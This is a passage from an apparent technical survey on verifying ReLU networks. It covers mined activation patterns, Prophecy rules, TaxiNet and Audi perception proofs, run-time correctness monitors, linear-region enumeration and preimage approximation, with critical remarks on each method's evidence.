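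Coarsen also needs one solver call per neuron. StochCoarsen saves calls by freeing many neurons at once. It keeps each neuron with probability θ, frees the rest and calls the solver. If the check succeeds, the freed neurons stay free; otherwise, it draws again. If a minimal pattern has s neurons, setting θ = e^(−1/s) means a draw keeps all of them with probability θ^s = 1/e, or about 37%. The team proves that the number of calls grows as s log n for n neurons, so the method needs few calls when s is small. With s at 480 and n at 1,024, the formula gives about 3,300 calls, more than Coarsen needs. In practice a few dozen were enough, probably because many minimal patterns exist and a draw has to preserve only one of them. However, StochCoarsen stops at a target size without checking whether it could free another neuron.

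OptAdvPrune makes little use of the solver, Marabou, calling it only at the end. It first applies standard attacks to the training images to produce adversarial examples, then keeps each neuron whose required state differs from its state on at least one of them. If an example violates the pattern at only one neuron, that neuron has to stay, because freeing it would make the example satisfy the pattern. If an example violates the pattern at several neurons, keeping one might be enough to exclude it, but the procedure keeps them all.

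The table shows the number of neurons in each pattern, the share of the digit's test images that follow the pattern, and the number of solver calls, all for the four-layer MNIST network.

| Procedure | Digit 0 | Digit 1 | Digit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined pattern, δ = 0.99 | 751 neurons, 71.5%, 1 call | 745 neurons, 70.1%, 1 call | 712 neurons, 75.2%, 1 call |
| Coarsen | 480 neurons, 98.8%, 751 calls | 491 neurons, 98.6%, 745 calls | 506 neurons, 97.5%, 712 calls |
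| StochCoarsen | 532 neurons, 93.0%, 33 calls | 559 neurons, 93.7%, 27 calls | 562 neurons, 93.6%, 25 calls |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 neurons, 81.3%, 15 calls | 630 neurons, 85.5%, 18 calls | 699 neurons, 84.1%, 21 calls |

If these figures hold, Coarsen removes about a third of the conditions and raises coverage from roughly 70% to 98%. However, each solver call had a five-minute limit, and Coarsen kept any neuron whose check timed out, so some of the "minimal" patterns may contain unnecessary neurons. The starting pattern for digit 1 covers 70% of test images here but 84% in the 2023 study, which used the same network and threshold, and there is no explanation for the difference. An appendix lists results for the other seven digits, but for six of them the Coarsen results match those for 0, 1 or 4 to the hundredth of a percent, which looks like a copying error.

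It is also unclear what Marabou proved. The abstract refers to global robustness, but the formal definition allows a proof over either all images or only those in a ball, and the description of the MNIST experiment doesn't specify which was used. Given the 2023 counterexample, the proof for digit 9 can hardly have covered all images, since Coarsen returns nothing when its starting pattern fails.

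The team also estimates how much the regions grew, by a factor of 10^9 for digit 4. They measure this with a box that extends from a central training image along each pixel until it leaves the region. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a box in 784 dimensions becomes a billion times larger when each side grows by just 2.7%, so the rise in test coverage is better evidence that the regions grew.

For large models, the patterns remain conjectures. Geng and colleagues applied OptAdvPrune to the last hidden layers of VGG-19, a photograph classifier, where a pattern can use any of 8,192 neurons. A proof would require a solver to reason about the whole network at every call, which the team considered impossible at this size, so they tested the patterns instead. They took images that the network classified correctly and that followed their class's pattern, and generated 100 adversarial versions of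 each. None of the adversarial versions followed the pattern.

That result is weaker than it sounds. The attacks were designed only to change the label, and an attacker who knew the pattern could try to preserve it as well. OptAdvPrune also uses the same two kinds of attack to choose its neurons. And the patterns reject most genuine test images too, between 59% and 77% of them in the five classes.

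Another way to deal with the limits of solvers is to accept a weaker guarantee. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) uses randomised decision trees to propose input regions where a property holds, and refines them by sampling. The statistical guarantees bound how pure the regions are and how much of the target they cover, but the regions may still contain exceptions.

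### Proofs within the range of observed values

The 2025 version of Prophecy still uses a solver but makes a narrower claim. Its rules can set thresholds on neuron values, whereas the 2019 rules used only whether neurons were on or off. Gopinath and colleagues demonstrated it on an MNIST network with two convolutional layers, a layer of 32 neurons and a final layer of ten. They mined rules for images that the network correctly classifies as a given digit, then passed the rule with the largest support to the solver, Marabou.

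The tool does not ask Marabou about every input that satisfies the rule. It goes through up to three rounds:

1. Each pixel, and each neuron in the rule's layer, may take any value between the lowest and highest seen on the supporting training images.
2. The pixels keep their ranges, but the neurons in the layer take the exact values they have on one supporting image.
3. The pixels take the values of that image too.

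In each round, Marabou checks separately whether each remaining digit can score higher than the intended one. It starts with the other nine digits, drops those it rules out, and moves to the next round if any remain.

The rule for digit 5 had a support of 4,332 images and passed in the first round, in 15 seconds. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, but only some of those that satisfy the rule. A new image with one pixel brighter than in any of the 4,332 supporting images may satisfy the rule and still lie outside the proof. The team reports that 78% of correctly classified test 5s satisfy the rule, but not how many fall within the pixel ranges the proof covers.

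The rule also reveals little about how the network recognises a 5. It concerns the final layer, whose ten values are presumably the scores of the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and the scores for all digits except 5 and 9 to stay below 1,800, which already guarantees that 5 outscores those eight digits. The score for 9 may reach 2,664, so the solver only has to prove that 5 outscores 9.

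The rule for digit 2 is more interesting because it uses on/off states in the earlier layer of 32 neurons. Its support was 917. In the first round, Marabou ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. The whole process took 20 minutes, and it guarantees only that the network won't classify inputs covered by the rule as 4 to 9.

If left to run, the procedure would still end in "proved", because the third round must succeed. Gopinath and colleagues present this guaranteed termination as an advantage, but the third round only confirms the network's answer on a single training image, which running the network once would also show. The second round is hardly better, because once every value in a layer is fixed, the later layers can produce only one output, whatever the pixels were. Since the tool carries over the digits it has already excluded, one "proved" verdict can combine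 a claim about a wide region for some digits with a claim about a single point for others. The verdict therefore means little unless the tool also reports the round in which it excluded each digit.

The rule for 2 was also meant to pick out correctly classified 2s. Marabou cannot check correctness, and about 5% of the test images that satisfied the rule were not correctly classified 2s. The team had the same problem with a network that predicts aerofoil noise. They wanted to show that its error stays below 0.192, but nobody knows the true noise level for inputs outside the data. They instead required the output to stay within 0.192 of the range seen on the supporting inputs, which the solver can check.

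The team's largest experiment used CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI that classifies an image by choosing the caption that matches it best. CLIP was right about 98% of the time on 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks. The team took 400 of its correct answers and 97 errors, recorded 263,168 values per image from one layer, and had Prophecy look for rules that separate the two groups. Prophecy received only these values and the labels, not the model itself, so Marabou could not prove any rules.

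On the training images, neither rule picked out an image from the wrong group, though the rule for errors found only 44% of the errors. On the test images, CLIP was right on 67% of those that satisfied the rule for correct answers and wrong on 36% of those that satisfied the rule for errors. The reported figures imply a test set of 100 correct answers and 49 errors, so labelling every image "correct" would also be right 67% of the time. The error rule picked out 11 images, 4 of them real errors, while 11 images chosen at random would include between 3 and 4 errors on average. The team sees potential in these rules, but with 263,168 values to choose from and only 348 training images, a decision tree can easily find thresholds that separate the two groups by chance.

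## Mined rules for camera-guided steering and run-time checks

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that helps steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Its input is an image from a camera on the aircraft, from which it estimates the cross-track error, the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error, its angle to that line in degrees. A controller steers by these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image. Each image has 360 × 200 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 216,000 input values.

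Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *Case Study*, used Prophecy to look for rules in three hidden layers near the output, with 100, 50 and 10 neurons. TaxiNet outputs numbers instead of classes, so they turned its behaviour into yes-or-no questions by asking whether the cross-track estimate was within 1 metre of the true value, whether the heading estimate was within 5 degrees, and whether both were. Decision trees then learned to predict the answers from which neurons were on. From 13,885 images with known positions, they obtained 396 patterns for correct estimates and 418 for incorrect ones, each with a support of at least 10.

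According to one rule, the cross-track estimate is within 1 metre if neurons 33, 53, 64, 67 and 71 in the 100-neuron layer are all off. This rule has a support of 1,792 images. A rule for errors requires neuron 53 to be on, so no image can satisfy both rules.

The team proved neither rule. Marabou could not handle this network, which combines convolutional layers with ELU neurons (a variant of ReLU that can output negative values). A simpler ReLU network trained on the same data was not accurate enough. The evidence is therefore statistical. On 2,777 other images, the best rules for correct estimates were rarely wrong, and those for incorrect estimates held more than 70% of the time.

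The team made heat maps of the pixels that most affect a pattern's neurons to see what the pattern responds to. For the rule above, the map highlighted the area between the aircraft's nose and the centre line, which experts expected the network to rely on. For the error rule, the maps highlighted a blue line on the ground in one scene and nothing in another. The blue line may have caused the network's error, but the team did not test this by removing the line.

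### Proofs on a smaller network

For formal proofs, the team used TinyNet, which does the same task with 32 hidden ReLU neurons after shrinking each picture to 16 × 8 brightness values. As with the aerofoil network, the solver could not check correctness outside the dataset, so the team instead tried to prove that the cross-track estimate never exceeds 10 metres, a limit based on the runway's dimensions.

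The team took runs of consecutive images that satisfied the same pattern and computed the smallest box containing each run. Marabou checked every input in the box that followed the pattern. It proved the 10-metre limit for 33 of the 111 runs of at least five images, and the longest run with a proof had 17 images. Some proofs also succeeded without requiring inputs to follow the pattern, which mainly served to select similar images. The team obtained no proofs for randomly chosen runs.

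This property limits the network's estimate, not the aircraft's position, although the team calls it a safety property. A network that always output "0 metres" would satisfy it, even with the aircraft on the grass. Boeing's network satisfies it automatically, because its code cuts off estimates at 10 metres. The counterexamples, which Marabou found in 19 of 58 runs from another dataset, are images for which TinyNet estimates an offset above 10 metres. The team presents them as scenarios in which the aircraft could leave the runway, but whether it would also depends on the controller and the aircraft's motion, which Marabou did not examine.

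### Rules about features people can name

In 2023, Gopinath and colleagues extended Prophecy to rules whose postcondition is a visible feature, such as a shadow on the taxiway. People label a small set of images, and a separate decision tree for each feature learns to predict its labels from neuron values. In an example from *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026), the feature is present if neuron 31 of a layer is at most 4.32 and neuron 45 is at most 1.94.

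*Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) reprints the original TaxiNet results, which came from 450 labelled images. A rule's precision is the share of images satisfying it that have the feature, and its recall is the share of images with the feature that satisfy it. The table shows six of the twelve rules.

| Feature | Precision on test images | Recall on test images |
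|---|---|---|
| Centre line present | 93% | 100% |
| Centre line absent | 100% | 12% |
| Shadow present | 100% | 69% |
| Aircraft left of the line | 100% | 75% |
| Aircraft on the line | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| No skid marks | 0% | 0% |

All twelve rules were perfect on the images used to learn them. On new images, they average 77% precision and 62% recall, and the rule for an aircraft on the line is wrong more than eight times out of ten. Rules for a second network, which detects objects in street scenes, average 74% precision and 32% recall.

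Formica and colleagues could not rerun the TaxiNet experiment because the network belongs to Boeing. They rewrote the method and tried it on MNIST digits and images of lymphoma tissue, where average precision exceeded 99% and recall was 60% and 46%, respectively. This test was easier, partly because the "features" were the network's own classes or groups of them, such as "circle" for 0, 6, 8 and 9. Some rules even use the network's final scores. The rule for 5, for example, starts by requiring what appears to be the score for 5 to exceed 6.68. For the lymphoma images, the team also kept only patches that a published network had classified with a score above 95%. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method works for features such as shadows or skid marks, which nobody trained TaxiNet to report.

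No solver can prove a feature rule correct, because the feature is defined only by people's labels. But such a rule can replace a phrase like "the centre line is visible" in a written requirement. A verifier can then check what the network does whenever the rule's neuron conditions hold.

### The Audi network and a learned input condition

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, carried out a proof of this kind. They studied an Audi network that reads camera images and computes the next waypoint and orientation for a car, as a standby for the main system. One requirement was that it must never suggest steering far left when the road bends right. "Far left" is easy to write as inequalities on the output, but nobody can write "the road bends right" as inequalities on pixels. The team therefore trained a small additional network,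 the *characterizer*, to recognise right bends. The argument has five steps:

1. Cut the Audi network at a hidden layer close to the output, so that the part after the cut is small enough to verify.
2. Have people label the training images by whether the road bends right. Train the characterizer to reproduce these labels from the hidden layer's values, with no mistakes on the training images.
3. Record the hidden layer's values on all training images and enclose them in a region S with flat sides. For example, if a neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, S limits it to that range.
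4. Have a solver search S for values at which the characterizer answers "bends right" and the rest of the Audi network steers far left. If none exist, no image with hidden values in S can produce this combination.
5. While the car drives, check that the hidden values stay in S, and give a warning if they don't.

This is an *assume-guarantee* argument. The solver guarantees the output assuming the hidden values lie in S, and the run-time monitor checks that assumption. The solver doesn't need to model pixels, because the characterizer and the rest of the network take the same hidden values as input.

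A region computed by bound propagation from all possible images would need no monitor, but it would include the effects of images such as pure noise and might be too large for a proof. Even the ranges from training data can be too loose, because they allow combinations of values that no training image produces, so the team sometimes recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons too.

With this method, they proved the far-left requirement conditionally. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight when the road bends right, and suspected that the network was at fault. For some other conditions, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, the characterizer did little better than random guessing, probably because layers near the output discard information that the output doesn't need. The training data came from one segment of the A9 motorway in Germany. The paper gives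 no solver times or accuracy figures for the characterizer.

The monitor doesn't check whether the characterizer classifies new images correctly. If the characterizer misses a right bend, the proof doesn't cover that image. Cheng and colleagues call the probability of such a miss γ and offer a statistical guarantee of 1 − γ, provided that the labelled training images get safe outputs. But γ is a share of all images, including those without bends. If 2% of images show a right bend and the characterizer misses half of them, γ is only 1%. The guarantee is then 99%, although the proof covers only half of the right bends.

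### Mined rules as a guard on TaxiNet

Rules can also serve as run-time checks without any proof. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, used mined rules to reject images on which TaxiNet was likely to be wrong. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and after a set number of rejections in a row it stops or enters a safe mode. The check accepted 9,125 of 11,108 test images, or 82.1%.

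The team also modelled the aircraft's actual position, which the TinyNet proofs had left out. They replaced the camera and network with a table of error probabilities. They sorted heading errors into three states, and TaxiNet assigned 2,139 of the 7,035 images in state 0 to state 1, so the table gives this mistake a probability of 0.304. They combined the table with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, then used a program called PRISM to calculate the probability that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

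PRISM's result follows mathematically from the model, but the error probabilities are estimates. The team added confidence intervals, which assume that the test images are independent and representative of those in operation. The model also gives every new image the same 82.1% chance of passing the guard, so the probability of three rejections in a row is about 0.6%. In practice, images taken moments apart look alike, so rejections would probably come in clusters.

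### DeepInfer: conditions computed backwards

Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024), in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, compute run-time conditions from a network's weights. Their tool, DeepInfer, is based on the *weakest precondition* from program verification, which is the broadest condition on a program's input that guarantees a given result. DeepInfer starts with a condition on the network's output (a value of at least 0.95 in their experiments) and works back one layer at a time.

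Suppose the output neuron turns a weighted sum z into 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The output is at least 0.95 exactly when z ≥ ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. DeepInfer then computes a threshold for each value that contributes to z. Many combinations of these values give the same sum, so it selects one with a least-squares inverse of the weights. Repeating this for every layer gives a threshold for each input feature.

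The least-squares step is unsound. For example, if z = x1 − x2 and the requirement is z ≥ 2, the least-squares solution is x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, so the conditions become x1 ≥ 1 and x2 ≥ −1. The point (1, 5) meets both conditions but gives z = −4. The "preconditions" therefore don't guarantee the required output, and a high output could still be incorrect. In effect, DeepInfer uses them as statistical evidence. It counts how often validation data violate each condition, takes the average as a threshold, and compares new data with that threshold to label predictions correct, incorrect or uncertain.

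The team tested 29 small networks on four tabular datasets covering diabetes, house prices, bank customers and credit. For the more accurate networks, they report a recall of 0.98 for DeepInfer, against 0.59 for SelfChecker, an earlier monitor that compares hidden-layer values with those seen in training. DeepInfer was also 3.27 times faster. But recall here is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts, so a monitor that accepts everything scores 1. In the detailed results for the four diabetes networks, DeepInfer accepted 184 of the 185 wrong predictions. The paper also gives inconsistent results for one of these networks, with DeepInfer rejecting none of the predictions in the detailed results but 79 of 153 in another table.

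Ahmed and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between violated conditions and wrong predictions, and of 0.98 between satisfied conditions and correct ones. The totals they publish for each network reproduce both figures to within about 0.01, which shows that the correlations compare whole networks, not single predictions. The bank data involve 59,248 checks per network and the diabetes data 1,224. Larger datasets have more satisfied conditions and more correct predictions, so the correlation between these two totals would be high even if the conditions were useless.

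### Re-testing the monitors

*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) tested DeepInfer, SelfChecker and Prophecy in a common framework. Two of its four authors also developed Prophecy. In these tests, Prophecy learned a decision tree at each layer to predict whether the network's output was correct, then combined the layers' predictions by vote.

The team reproduced SelfChecker's results on the only network supplied with it, but reproduced DeepInfer's results only for the diabetes and house-price networks. The scripts for the bank networks omitted part of the code, and those for the credit networks read some values from a file. The team had to modify DeepInfer to process images and SelfChecker to process tables, while Prophecy ran on both.

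They compared the monitors by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect detection of wrong predictions and 0 for guessing.

| Monitor | Average MCC, 29 tabular networks | MCC, one CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| SelfChecker | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Prophecy | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Prophecy's low image score came from having few wrong predictions to learn from. Balancing right and wrong examples raised it to 0.50.

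However, the counts behind this ranking are inconsistent. The study treats a wrong prediction as a "positive", so true positives plus false negatives should equal the network's errors. The first bank network made 202 errors, but this sum is 648 in DeepInfer's results, 538 in SelfChecker's and 232 in Prophecy's. In all 30 of DeepInfer's rows, true positives plus true negatives equal the network's correct predictions, and false positives plus false negatives equal its errors. DeepInfer's MCC therefore largely reflects the network's accuracy. The MCC is about 0.6 for most bank networks, which are right about 80% of the time, and about zero for the two that are right 49% of the time.

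If the labels in these rows are mixed up, DeepInfer flagged 151 of the first bank network's 202 errors, but also 597 of its 856 correct predictions. DeepInfer's MCC for that network would be 0.04 instead of 0.59. Pinconschi and colleagues have published their code and results, so anyone can check which reading is right.

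## Listing every linear region of a ReLU network

Each mined rule in the previous sections covers only some of a network's inputs. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so a list of all of them, each with its inequalities and its formula, describes the network exactly. To get the output for any input, one finds the region that contains it and applies that region's formula.

### The complete list for the small network

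The four-neuron network from the first section computes a = ReLU(x1 − x2), b = ReLU(x1 + x2), c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b), with outputs y1 = c − d and y2 = −y1. It has 2^4 = 16 conceivable activation patterns, but only six occur. If a and b are both off, c and d receive zero and are off too. If only a is on, c must be on and d off. If only b is on, c must be off and d on. If a and b are both on, three patterns remain (only c on, only d on, or neither on), because the earlier proof for "c on" showed that c and d are never on together.

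| Region | Neurons on | y1 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ x2, x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | none | 0 | tie |
| x1 > x2, x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | a, c | 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 | 1 |
| x1 > x2, x1 + x2 > 0, 3x1 > 7x2 | a, b, c | 0.3x1 − 0.7x2 | 1 |
| x1 > x2, x1 + x2 > 0, 3x1 ≤ 7x2, 2x1 ≥ 3x2 | a, b | 0 | tie |
| x1 > x2, x1 + x2 > 0, 2x1 < 3x2 | a, b, d | 0.4x1 − 0.6x2 | 2 |
| x1 ≤ x2, x1 + x2 > 0 | b, d | −0.1x1 − 0.1x2 | 2 |

The regions are six wedges that meet at the origin. The two wedges for class 1 lie side by side, and together they form the set where x1 > x2 and 3x1 > 7x2. The mined rule "a on, b off" is the second row of the table. It is sound, but in any disc centred on the origin it covers only 57% of class 1. The other rule proved earlier, "c on", covers both rows, so it describes the class completely. The earlier proof showed only that "c on" implies class 1.

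The list also shows how common ties are, a defect that earlier appeared only in isolated counterexamples such as the one at (−1, 0). The two scores tie throughout two wedges, which make up 28% of any disc around the origin. At (2, 1), for example, both scores are zero.

The number of regions depends on the definition of a region, even for this network. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in use that can give different counts. Counting activation patterns gives six regions here. Another definition counts the largest connected closed sets on which the network follows one formula. It gives five regions, because the two tie wedges have the same formula and touch at the origin, so they form a single region.

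### Two ways to build the list

One approach starts in a single region and crosses into its neighbours:

1. Run the network on any input and record which neurons are on. This gives the inequalities and the formula of the first region.
2. Find the inequalities that form the region's edges. An inequality forms an edge if a linear program can find a point that violates it and satisfies all the others.
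3. Cross each edge by reversing the state of the neuron responsible for it, and write down the inequalities of the new pattern.
4. Use another linear program to find the largest ball that fits inside the new region. If there is none, the pattern has no region. Otherwise, add the region to the list unless it is already there.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every new region until no more turn up.

On the small network, the search starts at (1, −1), where a and c are on. By switching b on, c off, d on and a off, in that order, it can reach five of the six regions, but not the wedge where all neurons are off. To enter that wedge from the starting region, a and c must switch off together, because both change state along the line x1 = x2. Reversing only one of them gives a pattern that never occurs. Similarly, b and d must switch off together to enter the wedge from the other side. To fix this, the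 search must reverse every neuron whose boundary lies along the edge it crosses.

Such coincidences require special weights, and many theoretical results exclude them. But they matter for networks deliberately designed to have many boundaries through one point. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) worked with such networks in *Hyperlyve* and report that RPM, an earlier edge-crossing tool, gave incorrect results on them.

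The other approach splits the input space one layer at a time:

1. Start with a bounded set of inputs, such as the square where x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1.
2. For each neuron in the first layer, use a linear program to check whether its on/off boundary cuts the set.
3. Divide the set along the boundaries that cut it. Within each piece, the boundaries of the next layer's neurons are straight too.
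4. Repeat the check and the division on each piece for every later layer.

In the small network, the boundaries of a and b cut the square into four triangles. The boundaries of c and d cut one of these triangles into three pieces and leave the other triangles whole. This gives six regions, including the one that single reversals missed.

Recent tools combine the two ideas. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) splits regions layer by layer, but finds the pieces of each region by crossing the boundaries between them. Wei, Qi and colleagues prove that this search finds every piece. A straight line between points in any two pieces stays inside the parent region, because that region is convex. Shifting one endpoint slightly makes the line cross the boundaries one at a time. The search can follow the same crossings, so it reaches every piece from any starting point.

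Hyperlyve builds the same tree of regions. Because pieces of different parents never overlap, separate processors can work on different branches without sharing a list of visited regions. It finds a region's edges with Qhull, a geometric program that also returns the region's corners, instead of solving a linear program for every neuron. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that the method finds every region, but their program discards any region too thin to hold a ball of a set minimum radius. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and no such cut-off, so the program could in principle miss a very thin region.

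### How long the list can get

A simple upper limit on the number of regions is 2^n for n neurons. When there are few inputs, a geometric argument gives a tighter limit. In a space with d inputs, m flat boundaries create at most C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d) pieces, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i boundaries out of m. Each layer can split every existing region into at most that many pieces, so the product of the layers' limits is a limit for the whole network. For the small network this gives 4 × 4 = 16, the same as the 2^n limit.

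Real networks have far fewer regions. Hanin and Rolnick showed in 2019 that for networks with random weights, the expected number of regions grows roughly as n^d/d!, where n is the total number of neurons. Depth therefore adds far fewer regions than the multiplied limits allow. The table compares both formulas with counts from the 2026 tools.

| Network | Inputs | Layer-by-layer limit | n^d/d! | Regions found |
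|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 64 neurons (AffineLens) | 5 | 8.3 million | 8.9 million | 2,149,855 |
| Four layers of 32 neurons (AffineLens) | 4 | 3 × 10^18 | 11 million | 2,294,901 |
| ACAS Xu, six layers of 50 neurons (Hyperlyve) | 5 | 2 × 10^38 | 20 billion | 39,835 |

The random-weight formula leaves out a constant factor, so only its order of magnitude matters. Its estimates are within a factor of five of the counts for the two AffineLens networks. The ACAS Xu count is surprisingly low, but it depends on which inputs the tool covered, which Yarbrough and colleagues do not specify. If they used the input box of one of the benchmark's written properties, the network could have many more regions in total.

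The AffineLens counts cover inputs between −1 and 1, and some may be too high. Wei and colleagues define a region as the largest connected set of inputs that share one formula, but their algorithm counts activation patterns. These counts differ whenever a neuron changes state without affecting the output, for instance because every neuron it feeds is off. As printed, the algorithm also splits regions where an output score changes sign, although the output layer has no ReLU.

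No method is fast on every network. For one hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues show that a fast algorithm can tell whether a network has more than one region, but counting the regions exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic problem such as 3SAT. With two hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-complete under the four definitions that depend only on the function the network computes.

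The proof turns a logic puzzle with n variables into a network with n inputs. As in Sälzer and Lange's repair of the older proof, inputs between 0 and 1 could cause false solutions. Stargalla and colleagues therefore add a function that is zero when every input is 0 or 1 and negative elsewhere, then apply a final ReLU. If the puzzle has no solution, the network outputs zero everywhere and has a single region. Each solution creates a small bump in the output around the matching input, which adds regions. A program that could always tell whether a network has one region or several could therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

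Stargalla and colleagues prove that, for networks with three or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to approximate the number of linear regions even within a factor of 2^n, where n is the number of inputs. The proof relies on specially constructed networks, so it does not rule out good estimates for trained ones.

Regions stay simple on average, even when there are many of them. Gaines and Bi (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that, except for special weights, the regions of a network with d inputs have at most 2d neighbours on average, however many neurons it has. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons but only five inputs, so its limit is ten. They also show that, regardless of the number of inputs, the shortest path between any two regions crosses at most (m + 1)^L edges, where m is the width of the widest layer and L is the number of layers. The small network's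 weights are special, but it satisfies both limits. Its six wedges form a ring, so each has two neighbours and is at most three crossings from any other.

### What Hyperlyve reached and what it certified

Yarbrough and colleagues ran Hyperlyve on a 64-core processor and compared it with RPM and Relucent, which also return the full inequalities of each region. The table shows results for five of their eight networks.

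| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions | Hyperlyve | Faster of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 5 × 128 | 236 | 4.6 s | 2.7 s |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 7, of up to 256 | 280,217 | 77.6 s | over 1 hour |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 × 50 | 39,835 | 8.0 s | 350.2 s |
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 × 64 | 734 | 4.6 s | 3.8 s |
| Rejoin | 8 | 2 × 256 | 6,370,164 | 940.2 s | over 1 hour |

The network listed as TaxiNet has two inputs, whereas the Boeing network in the previous section takes 216,000. Hyperlyve's advertised speed-up of more than 150 times comes from one comparison, with Relucent on ACAS Xu. RPM was 44 times slower than Hyperlyve on the same network, and another tool was faster than Hyperlyve on three of the eight networks. The clearest advance is on the largest networks, where only Hyperlyve finished within the one-hour limit. Wei and colleagues report no running times for AffineLens.

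None of these networks takes images directly as input. For image classifiers, Wei and colleagues only draw two-dimensional views based on two randomly chosen input values. The regions of convolutional networks look more regular in these views than those of fully connected networks, but the views show little about the thousands of other input directions.

Hyperlyve's main purpose is to prove that a physical system returns to its resting point after a disturbance. The standard way to prove this is to find a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity V that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. V plays a role similar to energy in a pendulum that friction slows down. Yarbrough and colleagues train a ReLU network to serve as V, list its regions and check each one:

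- **V is positive.** V is linear within a region, so its lowest value occurs at a corner. It is enough to evaluate V at the corners.
- **V decreases.** The slope of V is constant within a region. The program multiplies this slope by the system's direction of motion and uses branch and bound to show that the result is negative throughout the region.

If a check fails, the program returns a counterexample, adds it to the training data and trains V again. This is the propose-and-refine loop from the first section, except that the property is known in advance and the network changes until it satisfies that property. The program lists linear regions only for V. In some tests a second network controls the system, but it has no linear regions because it uses smooth tanh neurons.

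Checking that V is positive is co-NP-complete in general, but it becomes easy once the corners are known, so the hard part is listing them. For a two-joint robot arm with four state variables, V had 3,010 regions, and Hyperlyve checked the finished function in 143 seconds. The two leading tools from the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, tried to verify the whole domain at once and timed out after an hour. On an easier system with three variables, Vibecheck was faster, taking 8.4 seconds to Hyperlyve's 11.7.

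The check that V decreases leaves out a tiny box around the resting point, where every coordinate is below 10^−6, because rounding errors make a proof there impractical. More importantly, Yarbrough and colleagues treat the entire input box as certified, but a path that starts near the edge can leave the box, and nothing has been proved outside it. In one test system, x1 changes at the rate −x1 + x1x2 and the box runs from −10 to 10 in both coordinates. At (9, 9) the rate is 72, so x1 soon exceeds 10. The argument guarantees a return to the resting point only from starting points where V is low enough that the path cannot reach the edge.

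### Grouping regions by output

A user often wants to know which inputs lead to a certain output, such as "clear of conflict". Researchers call this set the *preimage* of the output, and a complete list of regions gives it directly. Adding the inequalities that describe the desired output to those that define a region leaves only the part of the region that produces that output, which may be empty. The union of these parts is the exact preimage.

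On the small network, no region contains inputs from two different classes, so each row of the table belongs entirely to one preimage. The two class 1 rows merge into a single wedge defined by two inequalities. The class 2 rows merge into the set where x1 + x2 > 0 and 3x2 > 2x1. Tied inputs form two separate wedges that no single set of linear inequalities can describe. In larger networks, a preimage is usually a union of many pieces that don't merge as simply.

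A preimage tells us more than a mined rule because it contains all the inputs that lead to the output and no others. However, the work of computing it exactly grows with the number of linear regions. Approximate methods give up one of the two guarantees. An *under-approximation* contains only inputs that lead to the output but may miss some, while an *over-approximation* contains all of them but may include others.

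PREMAP, a method by Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, can compute both kinds by bound propagation. We can follow the idea on the square where x1 lies between 1 and 3 and x2 between −1 and 1. There, c receives 0.3x1 − 0.7x2 and d receives −0.4x1 + 0.6x2, and the input is in class 1 wherever c − d is positive. Since ReLU never returns less than it receives, c ≥ 0.3x1 − 0.7x2. The sum that feeds d lies between −1.8 and 0.2, and over that range a straight line bounds the ReLU from above, which gives d ≤ 0.18 − 0.04x1 + 0.06x2. Subtracting the two bounds gives

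c − d ≥ 0.34x1 − 0.76x2 − 0.18.

The network is certain to predict class 1 wherever the right-hand side is positive. This one inequality covers 91% of the class 1 inputs in the square, and we found it without listing any regions. Splitting the square improves the result. If we cut it at x1 = 1.5, d is off throughout the right-hand part, so its bound there becomes zero and the inequality becomes the exact one, 3x1 > 7x2. PREMAP repeats such splits until the pieces cover enough of the preimage. It estimates the coverage by sampling but proves the claim about each piece.

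INVPROP, from 2023, computes over-approximations of a preimage. For a chosen direction in input space, it calculates a limit that no input with the desired output can exceed. The limits for several directions together enclose the preimage. This is useful for showing that a dangerous output cannot occur outside a known set of inputs, but it cannot show that every input inside the set produces that output.

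Both methods can handle larger networks than exact enumeration because their level of detail is adjustable. A loose bound takes little computation, and further splitting tightens it. With many inputs, a close approximation may still need a very large number of pieces.

### A short description in logic

Preto and Finger (2026), in *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks*, translate a ReLU network exactly into formulas whose length grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Their earlier method went through a list of regions and had to consider 2^n patterns for n hidden neurons.

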